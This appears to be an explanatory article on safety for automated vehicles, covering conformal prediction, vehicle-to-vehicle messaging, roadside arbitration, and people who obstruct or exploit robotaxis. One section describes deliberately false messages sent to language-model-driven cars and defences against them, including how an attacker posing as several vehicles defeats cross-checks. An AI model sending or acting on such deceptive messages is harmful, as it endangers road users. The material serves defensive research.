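where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 encounters and α = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the vehicle draws a circle with a radius of 1.8 metres around its next prediction, and the other car will be inside it with a probability of at least 90%. The planner then keeps out of the circle.

If the new encounter comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the circle's radius only if it is among the ten largest. This proof assumes nothing about the predictor; a bad one gets larger circles. It does assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the 100 encounters would not change how probable they are.

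The number of encounters limits how strict the guarantee can be. For α = 0.01 the rank is 99, the largest error on record. For any smaller α, the rank exceeds the number of errors and the circle becomes infinitely large. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million would take 999,999 encounters. Not every miss leads to a crash, since the other car may stray in a harmless direction, but a 10% miss rate is still far higher than people expect of a vehicle.

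The 90% is an average over encounters and over possible sets of 99 encounters. If narrow streets account for a fifth of encounters, the circle might contain the other car 97% of the time on wide roads and only 62% of the time on narrow streets. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a formula for the rate that a single set achieves. With 99 encounters, that rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky engineer can easily end up with 86%.

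Predictions made a second apart on the same drive share the same weather, street and drivers, so they are not independent samples. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026), which certifies a minimum clearance around a planned path, therefore calibrates over whole drive sessions. Under this approach, 10,000 predictions from 99 drives count as 99 samples.

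Choosing among candidate plans can also undermine a safety guarantee. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) scores each past trajectory by its largest prediction error over the whole planning horizon, so that the guarantee covers every moment at once. However, the guarantee does not hold simultaneously for all candidate plans. A planner that compares fifty paths and keeps the one that looks clearest will tend to pick one for which the prediction was too optimistic. Applying the guarantee to the chosen plan therefore requires assuming that the selection has not made that plan unrepresentative.

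### When the plan changes the prediction

If an engineer calibrates with a car that drives normally and then has it keep clear of the new circles, the car drives differently. People then respond to it differently, so the errors measured during calibration no longer apply. Binny and Dixit call this endogenous distribution shift, a change in the data caused by the vehicle's own behaviour.

Simulations of two and then three vehicles crossing a small area used a predictor that learned from the vehicles' past positions. One remedy was to recalibrate in four rounds, each time with data from the current version of the car, changing the radius gradually. Another also retrained the predictor in every round.

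| Simulation and method | Permitted misses | Actual misses | Collisions | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated | 15% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated and retrained | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, recalibrated | 10% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
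| Three vehicles, recalibrated and retrained | 10% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

The same calibration made the circles much too large with two vehicles and too small with three. With two vehicles, only the ego vehicle kept clear of the circles. It swung wide, so the other vehicle could drive nearly straight and became easier to predict. Some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, all of them kept clear of circles, so they all swerved more and became harder to predict, and four in ten predictions missed. An engineer therefore can't just add a margin and assume that the error is on the safe side.

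Recalibrating helps if the process settles. Binny and Dixit prove that it settles if each change in the radius alters the traffic so little that the next change must be smaller. With three vehicles, recalibration without retraining appeared to settle after four rounds, but the radius began to change again when they ran it for longer.

Their guarantee applies only after the process has settled. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, wanted one that holds in every round, including the first with a new plan. They add an allowance for the reaction that the new plan might provoke:

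new radius = measured radius + β × (change in the plan).

Here β is the most that a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's controls. The formula is circular because the new plan depends on the new radius. The method solves it with a number κ, which combines β with how strongly the plan responds to the radius. If the measured radius q is smaller than the current radius r, the new one is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). For example, if the car starts with 2 metres, pedestrians stay within 1 metre of the prediction, and κ is 0.5, the next radius is (1 + 1)/1.5 = 1.33 metres. The car then observes again and reduces the radius a little more.

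In the researchers' first simulation, a pedestrian shied away from a car while the predictor assumed that the pedestrian would walk straight on. The target was for 90% of pedestrians to stay within the predicted zone. With the allowance, the predictions stayed on target and the zone's radius shrank to about 0.78 metres. With a single calibration, the share of pedestrians who stayed within the zone fell almost to zero, as it did in the early rounds when the researchers recalibrated without the allowance. A second simulation, with small drones, showed no such collapse under any method. The researchers attribute this to the other drones having trained together to avoid collisions, so that they hardly changed their behaviour when the ego drone changed its plan. As with the learned conventions, the result is little evidence about drones that trained elsewhere.

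The method needs a starting radius that is already safe and a known β. The researchers can also estimate β from data, but their proof uses the true value. They prove that the radius converges when κ is below one third. Their drone simulation used κ = 0.6, and the radius still converged.

The weakest assumption for a car meeting an unfamiliar driver is that a small change in the ego vehicle's plan causes only a small change in the other driver's path. People at a junction often choose either to stop or to go. If the ego vehicle hesitates briefly, a driver who was about to stop may carry on instead, and a little over three seconds later will be about 17 metres further along than if they had stopped. A β large enough to cover that difference would make the radius too large to be useful.

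Several vehicles may also adjust their margins at once. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) calibrates a team of ground robots and drones together, giving each mission a score that allows for the robots' effects on one another. When each robot calibrated alone, ignoring changes in the others' margins, the drones in a formation fell below the 90% target after the fifth round. The shared method works because the robots run known software and exchange data. Two robotaxi companies would not share software or data in this way, so their vehicles would be in the position of the robots that calibrated alone.

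### When traffic differs from the calibration data

Traffic can change for reasons unrelated to the ego vehicle's behavior. For example, a company may calibrate its system in one city and deploy it in another, or schools may close for the summer. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that can be bounded mathematically.

The usual measure is the total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical traffic to 1 for traffic with nothing in common. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) restates a well-known result that the loss of coverage is at most this distance d, so

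chance of a miss ≤ α + d.

Suppose 10% of drivers in the calibration city cut in sharply and 40% do in the new one, and the cities are otherwise the same. Then d is at most 0.3, and the guaranteed limit on misses rises from 10% to 40%. Once d reaches 0.9, the limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

A method may still work when the bound on its coverage guarantees nothing. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which a bound based on total variation supports no coverage, while a comparison of the distributions of error sizes still supports 90%. Comparing error sizes helps because a change in traffic may have little effect on them.

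The company also has to know how large d is, and estimating it directly is impractical, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. To work around this, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give more weight to calibration data that probably resembles the present, such as recent data. Their bound applies the same weights to the distances, so old and unrepresentative data weakens the guarantee less. On Australian electricity records, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

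Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume that the change depends on something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce examples for the current density, calibrate on those, and enlarge the radius to allow for the model's inaccuracy. This kept a simulated vehicle safe under several kinds of change, while the standard method led to more violations. The method requires a limit on how far real traffic can differ from the generated examples. It also depends on observing what changes, and nobody can observe how many nearby drivers learned a different meaning for a headlight flash.

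Adaptive methods don't need such a limit, because they enlarge the radius after misses and shrink it after successes. *CoCoNav* (2026) uses one to steer robots through crowds and bounds the long-run miss rate. But a vehicle could keep its miss rate below 10% over a year and still get most of its predictions wrong in the twenty minutes after a football match. It also has to miss before it enlarges the radius, and it may meet any particular driver only once.

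None of this helps against someone who is targeting the ego vehicle. Leaving the circle had a probability of about 10% under the calibration data, but it is 100% for a person who knows roughly where the vehicle expects them to go and always goes somewhere else. The distance is therefore at least 0.9, the bound is 10% + 90% = 100%, and more calibration data would not improve it. To protect itself from this person, the vehicle has to consider their reachable set, which is every position they could physically get to in time.

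The same person hardly changes the average. If one encounter in a thousand involves someone like this, the bound on misses over all traffic rises only from 10% to 10.1%, and the company can still truthfully state a guarantee of about 90%. But if it became common knowledge that stepping out makes a robotaxi stop, and one encounter in ten involved someone taking advantage of it, the bound would double to 20%.

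## Messages between vehicles and roadside arbitration

At the crossroads without signals, the ego vehicle had to watch for more than a second to find out whether the car on its left would brake. V2X, the exchange of radio messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users, could give it the answer at once, but only if the message were true and both vehicles interpreted it the same way.

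### Four classes of cooperation

The usual vocabulary for such messages comes from J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), which the engineers' association SAE International first issued in 2020. J3216 distinguishes four classes of cooperation, and each requires the parties to have more in common than the class above it in the table.

| Class | What the message conveys | Example | What the parties need in common |
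|---|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | What the sender is doing or has sensed | Roadside equipment reports a pedestrian approaching a crosswalk | Units, map coordinates and a clock |
| Intent-sharing | What the sender plans to do | A traffic light broadcasts when it will change | Also the same meaning for each part of a plan |
| Agreement-seeking | What the sender would like others to do | Two vehicles arrange a merge | Also rules for proposing, accepting and settling ties |
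| Prescriptive | An instruction that the receiver will follow | A roadside computer tells a car to let another through | Also agreement about who may give orders, and when |

The crosswalk example comes from Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation*, an entry in an online glossary. Even this simple exchange can go wrong if the vehicles' clocks disagree. With a half-second difference, one vehicle will misplace another travelling at 10 metres per second by 5 metres.

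Connected Automated Driving's entry *Agreement-seeking cooperation* contrasts "What I plan to do" with "What I want you to do". Vehicles that make requests also need a shared rule for what counts as an answer. Suppose company A's cars treat silence as consent and company B's cars treat it as refusal. A car from company A proposes to go first, gets no reply and sets off. The car from company B, which ignored the proposal, treats its own silence as a refusal and sets off too.

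A vehicle can ignore a status report, a plan or a proposal, but not an instruction given under prescriptive cooperation. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Prescriptive cooperation*, transport authorities may be able to direct any relevant road user. Two companies then don't need to negotiate, but both have to accept the same authority.

### How CoSafe overrides unsafe vehicles

Researchers at Fudan University describe such a referee in *CoSafe*. A computer at the roadside takes over the vehicles it judges unsafe and leaves the others alone. It treats each company's driving software as a black box and repeats the following cycle at every time step:

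1. Each participating vehicle plans as usual. It then uploads its position, heading and speed, its planned path, and an overhead picture of its surroundings built from its own sensors.
2. The roadside unit merges these pictures with the view from its own sensors and predicts where everyone will be over the next three seconds. For participating vehicles it uses the uploaded plans. For human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians it uses a learned prediction.
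3. The unit checks for four hazards: a collision, a failure to stop at a red light or stop sign, a deadlock, and a vehicle that has stalled without a good reason.
4. For each vehicle involved in a hazard, the unit generates alternative paths and discards those that would hit other traffic or leave the road. It then looks for a combination without conflicts that keeps the vehicles close to their intended routes. Braking is always available as a fallback.
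5. The unit sends each unsafe vehicle a new path, which the vehicle follows instead of its own. A vehicle that receives nothing carries on with its original plan.

The unit checks for deadlock by looking for stationary vehicles that are waiting for one another in a closed loop. A stationary vehicle's latest plan may be to stay put, which doesn't show where it is headed, so the unit uses the path the vehicle planned just before it stopped.

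When two unsafe vehicles' paths cross, the roadside unit gives priority to the one that would reach the shared area first. It stores the decision because otherwise a small change in speed could reverse the order at every step, and both vehicles might keep stopping and starting. Neither vehicle needs the other company's priority rule.

### CoSafe's results on InterDrive

The CoSafe tests used seven driving systems on InterDrive, a set of 46 simulated routes. *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced these routes, which are designed to put two to eight test vehicles in one another's way at junctions, merges and lane changes. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for violations, and a perfect run scores 100. Collisions and deadlocks in the table are totals over all routes.

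| Driving system | Score alone | Score with CoSafe | Collisions alone | Collisions with CoSafe | Deadlocks alone | Deadlocks with CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 71.4 | 92.4 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| UniAD | 35.2 | 79.3 | 142 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| VAD | 30.9 | 81.6 | 133 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| LMDrive | 64.5 | 88.3 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| CoDriving | 68.0 | 91.8 | 40 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| CoLMDriver | 79.8 | 91.2 | 18 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
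| Autoware | 42.6 | 78.6 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| Mixed fleet | 55.2 | 83.0 | 51 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

On average, CoSafe raised the driving score by 70.03% and cut violations of all four kinds by 87.80%. The 70% is an average of each system's percentage gain, so the systems that drove worst affect it most. VAD's score rose by 165% and CoLMDriver's by 14%. The average score rose from 56 to 86 points. UniAD and VAD also caused about three quarters of the collisions. A commercial robotaxi that rarely crashes would have much less to gain.

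CoSafe reduced deadlocks by only 68%, and it increased them with VAD, because VAD alone usually crashed before a deadlock could form. CoSafe often stopped the cars in time, but when they were already too close for any forward path to work, it could only order them all to brake. It cannot order a car to reverse, so it could not have cleared the street in Austin where robotaxis met head-on.

The mixed-fleet test assigned TCP, LMDrive and UniAD to the vehicles on each route in rotation. CoSafe raised the average score from 55.16 to 83.00 and the share of perfect runs from 30% to 52%, without information about which system was driving which car. This is good evidence that one arbiter can handle several kinds of software. It is weaker evidence about incompatible protocols, because the mixed fleet's score without CoSafe was close to the average of about 57 that the three systems earned when each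 drove only among copies of itself. Mixing the systems apparently did little extra harm, and most of what CoSafe corrected was probably ordinary bad driving.

About one in six of CoSafe's interventions was unnecessary, meaning that no violation followed within three seconds when the same cars drove without it. An unnecessary override matters more than an unnecessary warning would, because the car follows the path it receives.

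The design aims to keep traffic safe from one step to the next if perception and prediction are accurate and cars follow their assigned paths closely, but the researchers do not claim to have proved that it does. All seven systems used one shared perception model, which made the vehicles' uploads uniform. Real companies would have to produce the same data format from different sensors, and agree to reveal their cars' plans and follow outside instructions. Late or missing instructions removed only part of the benefit. With TCP driving, the score fell from 92.4 to 83.1 when instructions arrived half a second late and to 90.3 when 30% of them never arrived, still well above the 71.4 that TCP scored alone.

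### Negotiation in ordinary language

It is hard to get competing companies to adopt a shared data format. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, argue that ordinary language could let vehicles built on different platforms exchange reasons as well as positions. Unlike a fixed format, language also lets a vehicle ask what a message means if it doesn't understand it.

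The Talking Vehicles project tested this idea in *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) and in a later version, *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Language models drove simulated cars, choosing a command such as "slow down" and writing a message every half second. The simulator described the scene to them in words, so they did not have to interpret camera images. In three scenarios, one vehicle could warn another about traffic the other couldn't see. In the other three (overtaking, merging onto a motorway and exiting one), the cars had to resolve conflicting plans.

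Without practice, cars controlled by GPT-4o-mini collided in 53 to 91% of cases, depending on the scenario, even when they could send messages. Sometimes the messages made sense to a human reader but the receiving car did not act on them. The cars then practised together for up to 60 runs per scenario, discussing each failure afterwards and writing down a joint strategy for next time. Collision rates fell to between 0 and 18%, and success rates rose to between 81 and 96%.

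Messages alone did not always help. At the motorway exit, untrained cars collided 33% of the time without communication and 53% of the time with it. Cars trained with the two methods that left out the joint discussion also collided more often there when they could communicate, although their results varied widely between runs.

The trained cars eventually settled on short signals such as "hold" and "go", because the models misunderstood more complicated sentences. That is sensible, but cars from different companies could develop different conventions for the same signal. "Hold" might mean "I am holding" to one company's cars and "you should hold" to another's. Cui and colleagues assume that every car communicates truthfully and leave partners with different conventions to future work. In the negotiation scenarios, a mediator decided whose turn it was to send a message, so the cars did not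 have to.

In CoLMDriver, cars whose planned paths conflict form a group and negotiate for up to three rounds. In each round, the cars take turns sending messages of at most 18 words, written by a small language model in each car. One car then scores the result for safety, efficiency and agreement and returns criticism for the next round. On InterDrive without other traffic, CoLMDriver scored 88.53, compared with 78.38 for cars that took turns in an order set by traffic rules. When every car negotiated with every other instead of within groups, the cars kept stopping and completed only 10% of their routes.

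CoLMDriver's advantage over fixed rules was largest in lane changes, where it scored 59 against 34. At junctions both had a success rate of 72%. In the supplement to *CoLMDriver*, adding 50 vehicles, 50 pedestrians and 50 cyclists lowered the overall scores to 77.09 and 69.71 and put the fixed order slightly ahead at junctions, with 66 against 63. This pattern makes sense because traffic law already gives a usable order at most junctions but gives little guidance to two cars that want to swap lanes.

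Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoLMIN* that cars can also deadlock while exchanging messages, when each keeps repeating one plan that requires the other to yield. Having each car propose several plans raised the InterDrive score by less than two points, both without added traffic (to 90.12) and with it (to 78.93).

None of these experiments paired negotiators from separate developers. In CoLMDriver, every car ran the same language model with the same written rules, including that a merging car yields to one going straight, so the cars shared the same priority rules before they exchanged any messages. The closest test to one with an unfamiliar partner used another benchmark, Town05, in which the surrounding cars announced their intentions but never changed their behaviour. CoLMDriver scored 81.49 on the long routes, against 73.22 for the best comparison system. This result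 supports sharing intentions, but it doesn't test negotiation because the surrounding cars couldn't respond.

Conversation also takes time. CoSafe measured an average of 4.8 seconds per planning step for CoLMDriver, in which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 48 metres. CoLMDriver reduces the problem by running a faster planner alongside the negotiation, and its score in merging scenarios dropped by only 6.62% when the simulation included the delay. The original Talking Vehicles models needed about ten seconds for each half-second decision. A much smaller model trained to imitate them took 0.14 to 0.20 seconds in the negotiation scenarios, which is fast enough for a few exchanges before a junction.

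### False and faulty messages

A message can be wrong because a sensor failed, because it arrived late, or because somebody wants to mislead the receiver. A digital signature can prove which device sent a message, but that device can still send a false position.

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of faulty messages in 32 simulated scenarios, each with four cars that described the scene to one another in words. The cars scored 55.94 with honest messages and 34.72 without any communication. When some messages were deliberately false, the score fell to 30.31, which is worse than no communication. The score was 39.60 when messages were lost and 42.30 when they were outdated.

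Their defence combines three checks. The first screens the message for signs of harmful intent. The second compares it with what the receiving car's own sensors show, allowing for the two cars' different viewpoints. The third compares messages from several senders, and each sender's latest message with its previous one. If a car reports that it is 40 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second, and a second later reports a distance of 60 metres, at least one of the reports is wrong. Each check produces a score, and the receiver averages the scores and ignores a sender whose average is too suspicious.

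With these checks, the driving score under false messages recovered to 51.27. The defence helped much less against outdated messages, raising the score from 42.30 to 46.26, perhaps because an old message was true when sent and otherwise looks plausible. Comparing senders works badly if one attacker poses as several vehicles, since the false reports then support one another. Gao and colleagues therefore also compare each sender individually with the receiving car's own observations. The same team designed the false messages and the defence, so a real attacker who studied the checks would probably do better.

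### Messages that can only add caution

A simple way to limit the damage is to let messages make the vehicle more careful but never less. The vehicle proceeds only if its own sensors show that the way is clear and no message warns against it. In one Talking Vehicles scenario, the vehicles arrived at roughly this rule by themselves. A car was trying to overtake a stationary truck, and the truck could detect oncoming traffic that the car could not. Under their joint strategy, the car would hold back if the truck sent a warning, but would act on an all-clear only if its own sensors also showed that the way was clear.

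Suppose the vehicle's sensors miss an oncoming car once in 1,000 cases and the sender misses it once in 20. If the errors are independent, both miss it once in 20,000 cases. If the sender lies and reports a clear road, the risk returns to one in 1,000, the same as without a radio. So a false all-clear cannot make proceeding more dangerous than it would be without a radio. A false warning can still do harm, because it can cause a sudden stop on a fast road or in the middle of a junction.

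The rule also removes much of the benefit of messages. At the crossroads, if the car on the left announces that it will yield, the ego vehicle must ignore the announcement and wait until it sees the car slow down, at least 1.3 seconds later. Behind the truck, it must edge out until it can see for itself. The small Talking Vehicles model never crashed in this scenario, but it ran out of time in about 17% of runs, and the researchers considered it too conservative when overtaking was safe.

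The chance of a false warning also grows with the number of senders. If each of ten nearby senders independently sends the vehicle a false warning in 2% of cases, the vehicle will receive at least one in 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of cases. Anyone who sends warnings continuously could keep it from moving.

Standoffs are the most serious drawback. Two cars on a narrow street can each announce "I will wait", and under the rule neither may act on the other's offer. If each instead asks the other to wait, both become more cautious and stay put.

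Experiments reported in *CoSafe* indicate how much deadlock can increase, although they tested safety software rather than this exact rule. An earlier safety layer, ARGUS, intervenes in each car separately. Across the driving models TCP, UniAD and VAD, it cut collisions from 296 to 61, but deadlocks rose from 14 to 40. *CoSafe* also reports a test of its own system without the deadlock and stalling checks, leaving only the ones for collisions and stop signals. With TCP, collisions stayed at 2, but deadlocks rose from 1 to 9, compared with 4 with no safety layer.

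A better rule would have the vehicle use messages only to choose among moves that its own checks already accept. If the lane is clear on both sides, "I am keeping right" can settle which side the ego vehicle takes. If the ego vehicle and another car have both stopped on a narrow street, "I will wait" can prompt the ego vehicle to creep forward, ready to stop if the other car moves. Waymo's software already treats suggestions from remote staff in much the same way. A false message could then waste time or leave the vehicle in an awkward position, but could not by itself send it into a space that its sensors show is occupied.

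CoSafe goes further and lets the roadside unit replace the vehicle's plan, so it can break deadlocks by telling a stationary car to move. But in the published design, the car does not check the new path against its own sensors, and the system was not tested with false messages. Checking the path would protect against a faulty or compromised roadside unit, but it would also block correct instructions that depend on something only the roadside unit can see. Nobody has measured how often that would happen.

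### V2X and traffic in 2026

All these results come from simulation. Production vehicles do not yet negotiate explicitly with one another, so agreement by radio between robotaxis from different companies remains a research proposal. The Fudan researchers still describe standard interfaces for prescriptive cooperation as a future development, and SAE International likewise presents J3216 as an aid to the "anticipated development" of cooperative features.

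Messages between vehicles would also help little in the early stages of adoption. If 10% of vehicles had compatible equipment and vehicles met at random, both would be equipped in only 1% of meetings. A roadside unit is useful earlier, because at least one vehicle would be equipped in 19% of meetings, and CoSafe can direct that vehicle around the other. However, a unit works only where it is installed, and the narrow streets and car parks where many standoffs happen are unlikely to be the first places to get one.

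## What counts as adversarial traffic

An adversarial road user chooses their behaviour to make the ego vehicle fail or give way. This includes both a commuter in a hurry and somebody trying to cause a crash, and a response that suits one can be useless or dangerous with the other. Messages between vehicles help most when both parties want to get past each other without trouble, and do little about a driver who wants the ego vehicle to brake.

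### A scale of behaviour

| Behaviour | What the road user wants | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | To get somewhere, without noticing the ego vehicle or the rule | A driver rolls through a stop sign while looking at a phone | Brake early, leave room and expect the person to correct the mistake |
| Aggressive for gain | To get there sooner, at anyone's expense | A driver forces a way into a line of traffic | Avoid the collision, but don't give up a turn just because someone edges forward |
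| Opportunistic towards automated vehicles | The same, at less risk because the vehicle will brake | A driver waits for human drivers but pushes in ahead of robotaxis | The same in the moment, and over time make the vehicle's habits less rewarding to exploit |
| Deliberately obstructive | To keep the vehicle from moving | Someone puts a traffic cone in front of it | Stop, look for a way round, protect the passengers and call for help |
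| Intent on collision | A crash | Someone brakes hard in front of the vehicle to claim on the insurance | Escape if there is room, and otherwise reduce the speed of impact |

Careless people are not adversarial, because they haven't chosen to affect the ego vehicle. Aggressive and opportunistic drivers are adversarial only about who goes first. They want to avoid a crash as much as the ego vehicle's passengers do, so the prospect of a delay or a collision can influence them. That prospect has no effect on someone who wants the vehicle to stand still, and someone who wants a crash would welcome it. Some attacks make a collision unavoidable, so a fair test of driving software uses solvable scenarios, in which at least one way of driving avoids the collision.

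An automated vehicle should brake for anyone in its path because it can rarely determine a person's motive in time. The motive matters afterward, in deciding how long to wait, whether to call for help, and how the company should program the vehicle for later encounters.

### Three hard cases

A driver who cuts in ahead of a robotaxi, expecting it to brake, is an opportunist if they would have waited for a human driver, and otherwise just aggressive. We can't tell which from a single cut-in. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* distinguishes deliberate exploitation from "implicit recalibration", in which drivers leave less room because they have correctly noticed that the vehicle brakes smoothly and reliably. In each case the vehicle should ease off until it has a safe gap again.

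A pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi wants to get past it and is gone in a few seconds. Someone who blocks it as a prank wants to hold it up, and stays because it has stopped. Both start by stepping into its path, so the best evidence of intent is how long they remain. If someone stays longer than crossing would take, the vehicle can back up, take another route or connect the passenger to remote staff. A prank can also be the start of a robbery. Stopping protects the person outside, but it also lets a stranger hold the car in place with the passenger inside.

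An impatient driver who misreads the vehicle's pause is making a mistake, even if the result looks like bullying. Suppose a robotaxi at a four-way stop waits an extra second because a van hides part of the junction, and another driver takes this to mean "after you" and goes. The two have followed incompatible protocols, and programming the robotaxi to respond by not yielding would penalize a driver who thought they had been offered the right of way. A clearer signal would help. Waymo (2024) describes icons on the dome of its cars' roof lidar that show pedestrians when the car is yielding, but a driver would still have to know that the absence of an icon means the car isn't yielding.

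### Interference with robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

In Denver, one man has reportedly stopped and egged Waymos about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. He pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a robotaxi and sets out cones, which the robotaxi's software treats as marking a no-go area (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). The Corolla is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). This may point to a motive, but nobody has confirmed one. Waymo put the cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office said it did not believe a crime had taken place, because there was no damage, and that it would work with the city's lawyers on another way to stop him. On December 3 it was still unclear whether police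 could charge him, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

Someone who puts a cone in front of a Waymo to stop it exploits a rule that protects road workers, so Waymo can't simply drop the rule. The software could ignore a cone that appeared a few seconds ago, but a firefighter may also put out cones in a hurry.

Other incidents are vandalism that also blocks traffic or traps a passenger. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports an attack on a Waymo that left its passenger helpless and in grave danger. On July 11, 2026, a man vandalised a Waymo in East Hollywood and disrupted traffic before police took him into custody (KFI AM 640, *Shirtless Man Vandalizes Waymo in East Hollywood*, 2026). Tangermann also recalls earlier cases of people slashing robotaxis' tyres, covering the cars in graffiti or setting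 them on fire during riots, as in Los Angeles in June 2025.

Press reports show that harassment happens, but not how often. Companies know of incidents that never reach the news, and the press doesn't cover uneventful trips. According to Stumpf, Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so obstruction like that in Denver is probably rare across the fleet, though it doesn't seem rare to the people running the Denver service.

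### The exploitation argument

Most exploitation would be much less dramatic than cones and eggs. The best-known argument that it will become common comes from Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, which treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken. In the original game, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The argument needs five premises:

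1. A pedestrian crosses if the benefit exceeds the chance of being hit times the harm, or B > p × H.
2. With a human driver, p is high enough to deter most people, because the driver may be drunk, distracted or a sociopath.
3. An automated vehicle stops whenever it physically can, so p is close to zero.
4. Pedestrians know this and can recognise an automated vehicle.
5. Nothing else, such as a fine, makes crossing costly.

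People will therefore cross whenever an automated vehicle has room to stop. Millard-Ball (2016) adds in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that automated cars may cut in ahead of one another, each relying on the other to brake. The 2018 paper compares the passenger's experience to a trip along a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children", as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

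*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) measures both the delay and the collision in seconds of the pedestrian's time. Soni and Fox expect people to value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds. If the figure is 2 million and crossing now saves 20 seconds, crossing is worthwhile when p, the probability of being hit, is below 20/2,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. A pedestrian making this trade would wait for a human driver who fails to stop once in 1,000 times, but would cross in front of an automated car that fails once in a million.

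The Drive reports that Millard-Ball's paper lists pedestrians' ability to recognise automated cars among its necessary assumptions. If pedestrians couldn't tell automated cars from human-driven ones, they would face the average risk, and with the failure rates above, crossing would not be worth the risk until more than 99% of cars were automated. But a robotaxi with sensors on its roof is easy to recognise.

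One reason to expect automated cars to stop every time is legal. Maclean's notes that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions, which gives them a strong incentive to avoid them. Yet *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a Washington Post journalist's recordings of more than a dozen Waymos that drove past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. These recordings weaken the argument less than they might seem to, because it requires only that a car brake for someone in its path, and a car that drives past someone waiting to see what it does can still do that.

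Some of the predicted behaviour isn't exploitation either. Millard-Ball observes that pedestrians now always yield to cars, even where pedestrians have priority. Someone who becomes willing to use a crosswalk is exercising a right they already have.

### Evidence that people take advantage

Millard-Ball's paper presents a model, which he had not personally tested when UC Santa Cruz profiled the work. Later research sometimes cites the paper as though it reported observations of pedestrians taking advantage of automated vehicles.

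The largest body of field data concerns drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* used recordings from Waymo's cars to compare 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of Waymos and 9.57 metres ahead of human-driven vehicles, and the difference was still nearly 2 metres at similar speeds. But 9.1% of the gaps ahead of Waymos were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% of those ahead of human-driven vehicles.

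The paper treats the higher speed of cars cutting in ahead of Waymos as support for exploitation, which seems wrong. The median car cutting in was 6.9 km/h faster than the car behind, so the gap was typically growing by nearly 2 metres a second. A driver who is pulling away can safely leave less room. The paper also acknowledges that the longer distance Waymos keep may make short gaps possible, and that nobody can observe intent in such data.

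In an experiment reported in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had 18 Dutch drivers watch an approaching car and lower a hand when it was no longer safe to pull out. The same professional drove the car every time to keep its behaviour constant, but in some runs it carried a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker. Participants accepted significantly shorter gaps when it did. After hearing good things about the technology, one group's average fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6. But participants followed the labelled car no more closely, and nobody actually pulled out, so a rash answer carried no risk.

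Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, gave 13 people in a driving simulator a cash bonus for finishing quickly and told them that the yellow cars were automated, defensive and quick to brake. Their safety margins did not differ significantly between turns across yellow cars and turns across other cars. An earlier German simulator experiment with 17 drivers found that people under time pressure were more willing to turn ahead of automated cars. Neither sample is large enough to settle whether drivers treat automated cars differently.

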